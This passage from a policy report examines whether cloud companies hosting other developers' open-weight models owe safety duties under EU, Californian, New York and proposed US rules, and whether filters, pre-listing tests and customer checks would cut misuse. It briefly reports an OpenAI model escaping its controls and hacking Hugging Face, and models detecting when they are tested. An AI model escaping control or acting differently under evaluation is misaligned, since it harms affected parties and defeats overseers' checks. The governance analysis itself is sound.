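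A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has another company develop one for it, and places the model on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. Microsoft did not develop Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it was not the first to supply it, because Moonshot AI had already released the model when Microsoft began selling it.

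The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models cover similar cases. A developer that uploads a model to an online repository hosted by another company is still the provider. The Commission also counts a model's first appearance through an API or a cloud computing service as placing it on the market. That example might include Bedrock, but it concerns how a model enters the market, not who the provider is. If Moonshot launched a model in Europe only through Bedrock, Moonshot would still be the provider, because the Commission gives that role to a developer that first supplies its model to another company in the EU.

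A cloud company doesn't have to check whether the provider has obeyed these rules, either. The Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on sale in the EU, and says the employer is not the provider and does not have to verify that the model complies. Amazon resells Kimi instead of just using it, but the same reasoning applies because the rules for general-purpose models bind only the provider.

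Once the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems apply, Article 25 may give cloud companies a small duty. It requires a company that supplies a component or service for such a system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical help it will provide. If a bank used a hosted Qwen model to score loan applicants, which is a high-risk use, this agreement would help the bank comply, but Article 25 would not require the cloud company to test whether Qwen helps people build weapons.

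### What the provider has to do

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some other paperwork, unless the model has what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

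Under EU law, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is almost the same definition as in the Seoul commitments, but the EU has made it easier to apply. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets the definition, and the provider has to argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing. It expects the level of capability needed to meet the definition to rise as models improve.

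By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train R1's base model, a third of the EU threshold, so R1 is probably not presumed to have systemic risk. DeepSeek also has until August 2027 to comply with the rules for R1, because it released the model before those rules began to apply in August 2025. It could claim the same delay for later versions built on the same pre-training run, since the Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one run as a single model.

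A newer and larger open-weight model could well exceed the threshold. Its developer would then have to do the safety tests, wherever that developer was based, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not. If the developer ignored the rules, the duty would not pass to Microsoft or Amazon.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a cloud company can rely on them fairly safely for now.

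### How a cloud company could become the provider

A developer can avoid the EU's rules if it excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU in a "clear and unequivocal" way. If another company still builds the model into an AI system and sells that system in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

The Commission wrote this rule for companies that integrate a model into a system, and did not mention companies that only host one. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A bare API adds little more than an address for requests, but a service with accounts, filters and a page where customers can try the model looks much more like a system. If the Commission treated such a service as a system, Microsoft could become the provider of a hosted model whose developer had excluded Europe. Otherwise, the model might be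 on sale in Europe with no company that counts as its provider.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 comes close to this case. Meta withholds the licence's rights from people who live in the EU and companies based there, but lets them use products that others have built with the models. Since Meta allows some use in the EU, it has probably not excluded that market clearly enough to stop being the provider.

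A cloud company can also become a provider by modifying a model. The Commission treats it as one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its safety framework. MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version of R1, was far below that threshold.

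If a company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission substitutes one of two fixed thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which is also Microsoft's default. For any other model it is a third of 10²³, a hundred times lower. A company would reach the lower figure by training a model with 37 billion active parameters on about 150 billion tokens:

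3.3 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 150 billion

That is a large project, but a cloud company could afford it. Even then, the company would mostly just have to document its changes and the data it used. It would have to run safety tests only if the original model had systemic risk.

Customers can also fine-tune a hosted model through an API, which makes it harder to tell who has modified it. The Commission writes that control over the weights may be an important factor. On Microsoft's serverless API, the customer chooses the training data but cannot download the result, so Microsoft controls the weights. The Commission leaves such cases to be assessed case by case. It also says that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and that its approach may change as the market develops.

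### The EU's Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

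The code helps companies meet duties they already have under the Act. Amazon has those duties only for models of which it is the provider, such as Nova, and signing the code does not make it the provider of Kimi. The developers of many hosted models have not signed. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. All these companies must still obey the Act, but they must show their compliance in some other way.

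### California's definition of deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also tell the state about serious incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

The definition of "deploy" in California's SB 53 fits cloud companies well. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company deploys a frontier model when it lets someone else use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other programs. Google does this whenever it adds a frontier model to Model Garden, whoever developed it. Hosts would be bound if the law put duties on everyone who deploys such a model, but it doesn't.

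Instead, they put the duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's and about 30 times the computation DeepSeek used to pre-train the base model for R1. A model of the same design would have to be trained on about 450 trillion tokens, instead of 14.8 trillion, to reach it. The developer's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also count toward the threshold, but a quite capable hosted model can still fall well below it.

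The harder case is a cloud company that is itself a frontier developer, as Google almost certainly is because of Gemini. Most of the duties concern the developer's own models. Google's framework, for example, must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and Google must report incidents that involve "its" frontier models. But a frontier developer must also publish a report before or while deploying "a new frontier model", and this duty is not explicitly limited to the developer's own models.

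Read literally, this would require Google to publish a report when it added another company's frontier model to its catalogue. The report's required contents make that reading unlikely. A large developer has to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, and the law does not require that framework to cover other companies' models. The report must also include the frontier developer's website and a way to contact it, which would be odd if another company were publishing the report. A model that Moonshot had already released also might not count as "new" when Google listed it.

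Even if a court accepted the literal reading, the ruling might not achieve much. The basic report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, all of which Google could copy from the developer's page. The summary of risk assessments would be more useful, but Google could answer that it had done no such assessments under its framework.

Incident reports would be more valuable. If a customer used a hosted model in an attack that killed more than 50 people, Google might have the best evidence of how the model had contributed. California law does not clearly require Google to report such an attack unless the model is Google's own. But members of the public can report incidents to the state, so Google could report it voluntarily.

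California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. Lowering only the compute threshold would bring in more models, but the duties would still fall on whoever trained them.

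### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states define "deploy" and "frontier developer" in essentially the same way, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm DWT, concludes that companies that "only use, deploy, license, host, or build applications" on others' models are not frontier developers. That excludes a specialist host that trains no frontier models, but it leaves the question open for Google, which also develops them, though the arguments about the report in California apply equally in New York.

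New York also has a provision that California lacks. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Hosts operate models, and the provision again does not require the model to be the developer's own. The clause on fines refers more broadly to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a statement, but it applies only where the section requires a statement, which it does only for large frontier developers.

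This provision would change little for the three cloud companies. A company files one statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and Google would need to file one for Gemini anyway. The statement does not have to describe the models the company runs, so New York would not learn from it whether Google had tested a hosted model or how it filtered the model's answers.

The state's Department of Financial Services, which oversees the law, could clarify how it applies to companies that both develop and host models. The amendments give the department broad power to make rules, which California did not give its own agency. The department probably could not extend the law to companies that only host, because the legislature defined a frontier developer as someone who trains a model. The federal government may challenge both state laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to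 contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers the two laws prime targets.

### An earlier attempt to bind cloud companies

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to operators of large computer clusters, such as cloud companies, as well as to model developers. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required these operators to know who their customers were and to be able to shut down machines used to train an advanced model.

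Those duties concerned training. A cloud company that rented processors to Moonshot to train Kimi might have had to check Moonshot's identity, but not that of a customer who only sent prompts to the finished model. Still, the bill's drafters evidently knew how to regulate companies that own computers but do not develop the models on them. The narrower law that the legislature passed a year later included no such duty.

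### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. It does not describe separate duties for cloud hosts, so whether each bill applies to hosts would depend on how it defines a developer and a release.

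Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its backers. According to the sponsors' summary, cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties vary with the size of the AI developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. On that description, Amazon would have these duties for its own frontier models but not for Kimi K3. Trahan later proposed a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three bills. It would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

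Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act might affect hosts more, because it would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Suppose Moonshot published a model's weights in China without asking for approval. An American regulator could do little about the publication, but it could forbid Amazon to sell the model if adding it to Bedrock counted as a release. If only the developer's publication counted, the approval rule would not cover Amazon's service. The White House commitments are also unclear about what counts as a release, but the ambiguity would matter more in a licensing law, since a company could face penalties for guessing wrong.

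The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one House Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. If only developers are liable, someone harmed by a hosted Kimi model would have to collect damages from a company in Beijing, which would be difficult. Extending liability to the host would help such victims.

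### The child-safety principles

The clearest promise about hosting is in *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a set of principles from April 2024. Two American non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, organised it. Thorn develops technology to combat child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human brings together people who work on responsible technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, as did model developers including Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

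The signatories promised to assess their own models for the ability to generate child sexual abuse material, and to add safeguards before hosting them. They separately committed to "responsibly hosting third party models" while minimising the hosting of models that generate such material, and to have clear rules against those models.

This promise covers DeepSeek on Azure and Kimi on Bedrock, regardless of whose models they are. If Amazon learned that an image model in its catalogue readily produced abuse images, it could not say that the promise applied only to Amazon's own models. But the signatories promised less for third-party models than for their own. They did not expressly promise to test each one before hosting it, and "minimises" allows for some harmful models being hosted despite their efforts. Amazon's automatic check for abuse images on Bedrock is consistent with the aim of the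 principles, but it detects individual images and does not assess a model before Amazon lists it.

The promise also covers only one kind of harm. It matters most for image and video generators, and for versions of open image models that people have trained to produce abuse material. Hosting a text model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent would not breach it.

In April 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google promised to host third-party models responsibly. In May they signed the Seoul commitments, which do not mention hosting. A lawyer for one of the companies could fairly argue that they knew how to make a promise about hosted models and did not make one in Seoul. This is moderate evidence for the narrow reading of the Seoul pledge. It would be stronger if the same people had drafted both texts, but non-profits organised the April principles and governments organised the Seoul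 commitments. The April principles also show that all three companies accepted some responsibility for other developers' models, so they cannot easily claim that a host has no part in safety.

### The Hiroshima code and the India summit

The G7 countries published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023, and the companies' reports to the OECD, discussed earlier, describe how they follow it. According to its full title, the code is for "Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems". Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop such systems, but the title suggests that the code concerns what they do as developers.

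Some of the code's actions would still make sense for a host. For example, organisations should look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment, which a cloud company can do for the models it runs. The G7 went further towards covering hosts in December 2023, when it published guiding principles for "all AI actors" and asked each to apply them as appropriate to its role. A host is surely one of these actors, but "as appropriate" lets it decide what its role requires, and the principles are voluntary.

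The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, from the February 2026 AI summit, are less relevant. Companies that joined promised to share aggregated information about how people use AI and to improve the evaluation of models in more languages and settings. A cloud company could include data about the models it hosts in the usage information it shares, but neither promise would require it to test Kimi for severe risks or watch for misuse.

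### Guidance for hosts

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advises developers on preventing people from using their models for attacks or weapons. The first draft, from July 2024, dealt mainly with the companies that first develop a model. The second, from January 2025, added more on others in the supply chain, including those who host or distribute models. But the guidance is voluntary, and most of it still concerns developers.

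The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose founders include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, went further in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024). The paper treats model hosting services as a separate group, alongside the companies that develop a model, adapt it or build applications with it, so that each safeguard can be matched to whoever can apply it. For instance, a developer can filter the training data, but a hosting service is better placed to set rules for the models it lists, respond to reports of misuse and remove a model.

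That division of work fits a managed API well. Moonshot would be responsible for making Kimi safer before publishing the weights, and Amazon for controlling access on Bedrock. But the Partnership's paper is advice, and membership does not commit the three companies to following it.

The table covers a cloud company that hosts another developer's model without changing it.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Is an unmodified hosted model covered? |
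| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The provider, normally the developer | The developer has duties but the host does not, except perhaps if the developer has excluded the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, for models of which they are the provider | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Companies that have trained a frontier model | Probably not, though a literal reading could require a report from a host that also trains frontier models |
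| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Companies that have trained a frontier model | Probably not; the disclosure statement concerns the company and not the hosted model |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developers, according to the sponsors' summary of the July version | Not on that description |
| MONITOR Act, a bill | Companies that release advanced models | Depends on whether listing a model counts as a release |
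| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | AI companies, with liability for developers | Unclear |
| Child-safety principles, 2024 | Signatories, including all three clouds, voluntarily | Yes, but only for child sexual abuse material |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers of advanced AI, voluntarily | Not clearly; the later principles for all AI actors are broader |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Signatories, voluntarily | No safety duty for hosts |
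| NIST AI 800-1, draft | Nobody | Some advice is relevant to hosts |
| Partnership on AI guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Yes, as advice to hosting services |

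## Whether binding hosts would reduce risk when anyone can download the weights

Existing laws and pledges require little of a cloud company that hosts another developer's model. Whether stricter duties would help depends on whether a criminal gives up when Amazon refuses a request to Kimi K3 or opens an account with another host, which can take only a few hours.

### The case against host duties

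Anyone can download the weights and run them without the host's safeguards. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists rate limits, access controls and monitoring among the protections that users bypass this way. Criminals may also find a more compliant model elsewhere, because people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

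Dario Amodei made a related argument for Anthropic in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that a ban would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use. The second point is true of downloaded copies, but Amodei did not discuss hosts, and Microsoft already filters and monitors the copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it sells directly.

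Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, as did many smaller hosts, including Fireworks AI and Together AI. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They did not address whether a host should test or filter the models it sells. Requiring a filter on Amazon's Bedrock would leave the weights as free to download as before, so opposing limits on open models doesn't settle whether to regulate hosts.

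Cloud companies can also argue that they sell neutral infrastructure. Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that the Drupal project does not become responsible merely because someone builds a fraudulent website with its code. He would make AI developers responsible for testing, and distributors only for showing where a model came from and that its files are intact.

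But the distributors Buytaert describes are sites like Hugging Face, which hand over files and do not see what people do with them. On a managed API, the host runs the model for every request and charges for it. Buytaert argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controls the relevant choice, which would give such a host more duties than a download site. He also points out that many American states can hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar can be liable even though the customer could have bought a drink elsewhere.

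Privacy is a stronger objection, at least to monitoring. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares monitoring individual requests to surveilling communications, and notes that it is unclear how much monitoring privacy law allows. A filter that checks a prompt and then discards it intrudes much less than a log that employees can read.

Strict duties might also push users towards less careful hosts. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move activity to places where nobody can audit it. As evidence, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

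This evidence concerns outright bans. An employee who wants help with a spreadsheet has no reason to leave Bedrock because it refuses questions about nerve agents. Gomes also expects monitored clouds with subsidised access to keep more activity where auditors can see it, which, if anything, supports careful hosting. Amazon and Google store no prompts to most open-weight models by default, so they would lose little visibility if some users left.

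### What a host adds

Supporters of host duties reply that public weights are of little use to someone who can't run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. If each chip cost $4 an hour to rent, all 20 would cost $80 an hour, or about $58,000 for a 30-day month. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the cost.

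A job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost $46 on a managed API at Microsoft's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Renting 20 chips to run the downloaded model instead would cost $640 for an eight-hour day. A ransomware gang could easily afford the chips, but it would also need someone who could run the model across several servers. An amateur might lack both the money and the skill.

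Hosting therefore lets more people use a large model. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* said that publishing Kimi K3's weights would "unlock" computing capacity that other companies had built, and called this "an amplifying effect". Wider access benefits Moonshot and honest users, but it also helps some dishonest ones.

Smaller models cost less to run privately, and the cost falls over time. A compressed copy of Qwen3-32B fits on a good gaming computer. Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, a $640 job would cost about $71 after one year and $8 after two. These figures are based on prices for hosted models, so the cost of running a model privately may fall more slowly. Still, host duties would reduce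 risk most soon after a model's release, and less as similar abilities became cheap to run at home.

Hosts can also identify customers and cut them off. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that companies renting out computing power could act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Ansari rated 20 safeguards that apply while a model is in use, including filters, customer identification and rate limits. Ansari found 13 adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, three against a state, and none against a state that ran the model on its own machines.

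These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and a second person checked only seven of the safeguards. But they fit how the safeguards work. A separate filter keeps working even if someone has trained the model not to refuse, unless that person also controls the service. Someone who runs the model privately can leave the filter out.

Supporters can add that hosts profit from each request and already monitor closed models, so they have the money and tools to monitor open-weight models too. This makes it fairer to impose duties on them, but it doesn't show that the duties would reduce harm.

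### The marginal risk of hosting

The marginal risk of hosting is the harm that happens with the service minus the harm that would happen without it. It differs from the marginal risk of publishing the weights, which depends on what people could do before the model came out. Microsoft can't undo Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi, so only the marginal risk of hosting is relevant to what Microsoft should do.

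Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use open-weight models on the three large clouds for cyberattacks, and that each would cause $50,000 of damage. New duties stop 60 per cent of them from using these clouds, but a share *s* of those stopped switch to another host or to their own machines and do the same damage. These figures are invented.

Harm prevented = 1,000 × 0.6 × $50,000 × (1 − *s*) = $30 million × (1 − *s*)

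| Share who switch | People stopped altogether | Harm prevented per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 600 | $30 million |
| 50% | 300 | $15 million |
| 80% | 120 | $6 million |
| 90% | 60 | $3 million |
| 99% | 6 | $0.3 million |

If the duties cost $3 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest customers, they are worth having as long as fewer than 90 per cent of the criminals they block go elsewhere. The case against host duties therefore holds only if nearly all of those criminals would go elsewhere or the duties are expensive.

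The average can mislead because the most dangerous people are also the most likely to switch. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 are amateurs who would each cause $10,000 of damage, and 100 are professionals who would each cause $410,000. The total is still $50 million. If half of the amateurs and 95 per cent of the professionals switch, about 55 per cent of the whole group switches, and the formula gives nearly $14 million of harm prevented. The true figure is about $4 million, because the duties stop 270 amateurs but only three professionals.

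The share of attackers who switch hosts also depends on which hosts the duties cover. An attacker who left Microsoft for Moonshot would pay $40 instead of $46 for the same job on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Switching would take a few minutes and no technical skill if the duties applied only to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If they applied to every commercial host in America and Europe, an attacker would have to find a host elsewhere or run the model privately. A law covering all hosts would therefore prevent much more harm than a pledge by three companies.

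### Where attackers get their models

The best recent evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November, describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built for authorised security tests that direct an AI model through an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

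Both sides can use this finding. The attackers' use of open models supports the view that attackers can manage without a closed model and its safeguards. But Martin's article doesn't give the share of attackers who used open models, or establish whether those models ran on private machines, at specialist hosts or on a large cloud. Host duties could have prevented only the attacks that depended on a host.

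Some criminals pay the resellers for access to models on someone else's machines, even though free weights are available. This weakens the claim that nearly all attackers would run their own models, although these criminals may be paying for closed models, which they can't download. Buying from a reseller also lets them avoid customer checks, because they never have to open an account with the original provider.

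How much binding hosts would reduce risk also depends on attackers' skills. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged it almost certain that most groups other than the most capable states would use or adapt existing commercial and open-source models. CyberScoop reports that experts warn that low-level criminals, who lacked the skill or resources for serious attacks, are among the biggest beneficiaries of widely available AI tools. These criminals are the attackers a host is most likely to stop, provided that other hosts would refuse them too.

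The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Patching computers may therefore do more to reduce ordinary cyberattacks than regulating hosts would. The same approach doesn't work for biological weapons, because nobody can vaccinate a population against a new virus in a few days.

### How hosting raises the baseline

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only replicates abilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. A cloud company that claims its service adds almost no risk therefore usually has no measurement to support that estimate.

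Microsoft's safety framework lets it compare its own models with open-weight ones, so Microsoft can influence the baseline for its own models. When it makes Kimi more useful to ordinary customers, a new Microsoft model looks less dangerous by comparison.

The weights would be public anyway, but not every attacker could use them unaided. A government can run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the weights alone, whereas an amateur can use it only through a host. Microsoft could account for this by naming the attacker in each comparison and counting an open-weight model as available only if that attacker could use it without Microsoft's help.

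Hosting as a whole may add a large risk even if each host adds almost none. Suppose that 12 companies sell access to Kimi K3. Each can correctly say that its withdrawal would change almost nothing, because its customers would move to the other 11. But if all 12 withdrew, many amateurs would lose access. Regulators should therefore measure the effect of hosts as a group.

Small increases can also add up. If ten successive models each raised the expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, each comparison would show only a small change, but the total would rise by 63 per cent. A company could guard against this by also comparing the expected harm after each new release with its level on a fixed date, such as the day the company published its framework.

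### Testing before listing

Just Security proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. Testers would check whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons and whether humans might lose control of it. The government could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. Amodei likewise supports mandatory tests before release. If a foreign developer has already published a model's weights, an American regulator could most easily enforce such a rule on the companies that host the model.

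The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has also recommended tests before developers make the most capable weights widely available. It wanted the tests to account for distribution through hosting platforms as well as use by the developer.

Hosts can't safely leave the tests to developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the paper's four proposed practices, and most met none.

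Testing a model before listing it can keep a dangerous model from people who need a host, though it comes too late to stop those who can run the public weights themselves. Delay is a more serious problem. CAISI took a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, and if listing took that long, customers would go to exempt hosts. Repeating the tests at every host would also waste effort and burden small hosts most. A government institute could instead test each model once and share the results with every host.

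The tests may also miss dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and that fine-tuning after release can weaken safeguards that looked adequate. A host would need to repeat the tests after significant changes.

Buytaert would block a model's publication only if there were clear evidence that the model made catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would not just shift access elsewhere. That is a sensible standard for banning publication. Keeping a model off commercial clouds is less restrictive, because researchers can still download it, so weaker evidence should be enough to justify it.

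### A minimum filter

A law could require every host to apply a fixed minimum filter, at least to block help with mass-casualty weapons. Unlike a test, a filter lets the host sell a capable model while refusing its most dangerous uses.

A broad filter on hacking requests would hurt defenders. During a test in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its controls and hacked Hugging Face. According to Just Security, Hugging Face then asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's guardrails blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead. A hospital under attack might not have machines that could run such a model, and if every host had to block hacking requests, it couldn't use a hosted model either.

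The signatories of the open letter make this kind of argument when they write that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. If he is right, lawmakers should start with biology, where a filter would hinder defenders little and could prevent the most harm.

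Legislators would also have to specify what the filter must do. Ansari notes that cloud companies and developers have built their filters so differently that one rule could not apply to all of them in the same way. Microsoft's default filter would satisfy a law that required only "a content filter", yet it barely reduced malware in PointGuard AI's test. A better rule would set a minimum share of dangerous requests a filter must catch and a maximum share of harmless ones it may block.

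Hosts could also refuse to run models that people have altered for harmful purposes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face can remove these models under their terms of service. This would be harder on Bedrock, where customers can import their own weights, because altered models aren't labeled as such. Amazon could send each imported model a few hundred dangerous requests and put a stricter filter on any model that complied.

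### Customer checks and patterns of use

Banks have to know who their customers are, and the Biden administration proposed a similar rule for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to determine whether foreign users were training AI models in their data centres, according to ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers*. A rule for hosts would have to cover people who only send requests to a finished model.

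A company that trains a large model signs a big contract and is easy to identify, whereas a managed API may serve far more customers, many of them small, whose software sends requests automatically. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also cites an industry think tank's objection that customer checks conflict with privacy rules. A host could reduce both problems by checking identity only above a certain volume of use, or only for the models best at hacking and biology.

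Criminals could still get around identity checks by buying access through resellers or stealing it. But a reseller needs many accounts, and the checks would make each one more expensive to open and replace. They would also reach some people whom a filter can't, since anyone who runs Kimi K3 on rented chips is still a customer of the company that owns the chips.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests that hosts combine weak signals of misuse. If a classifier flagged a customer's requests as possibly dangerous and the customer's computing use also jumped, the host could inspect selected logs, unless the customer was verified and the activity fitted its known business. A security company that routinely searches for software flaws would then attract less attention than a new account that suddenly started doing so.

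The paper acknowledges that searching for flaws may not use enough computing power to stand out, and that monitoring on this scale may not be legal or commercially viable. It also says that a host can measure how hard the chips on its rented machines are working, but that checking what the model writes without exposing the customer's text may require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a program uses it.
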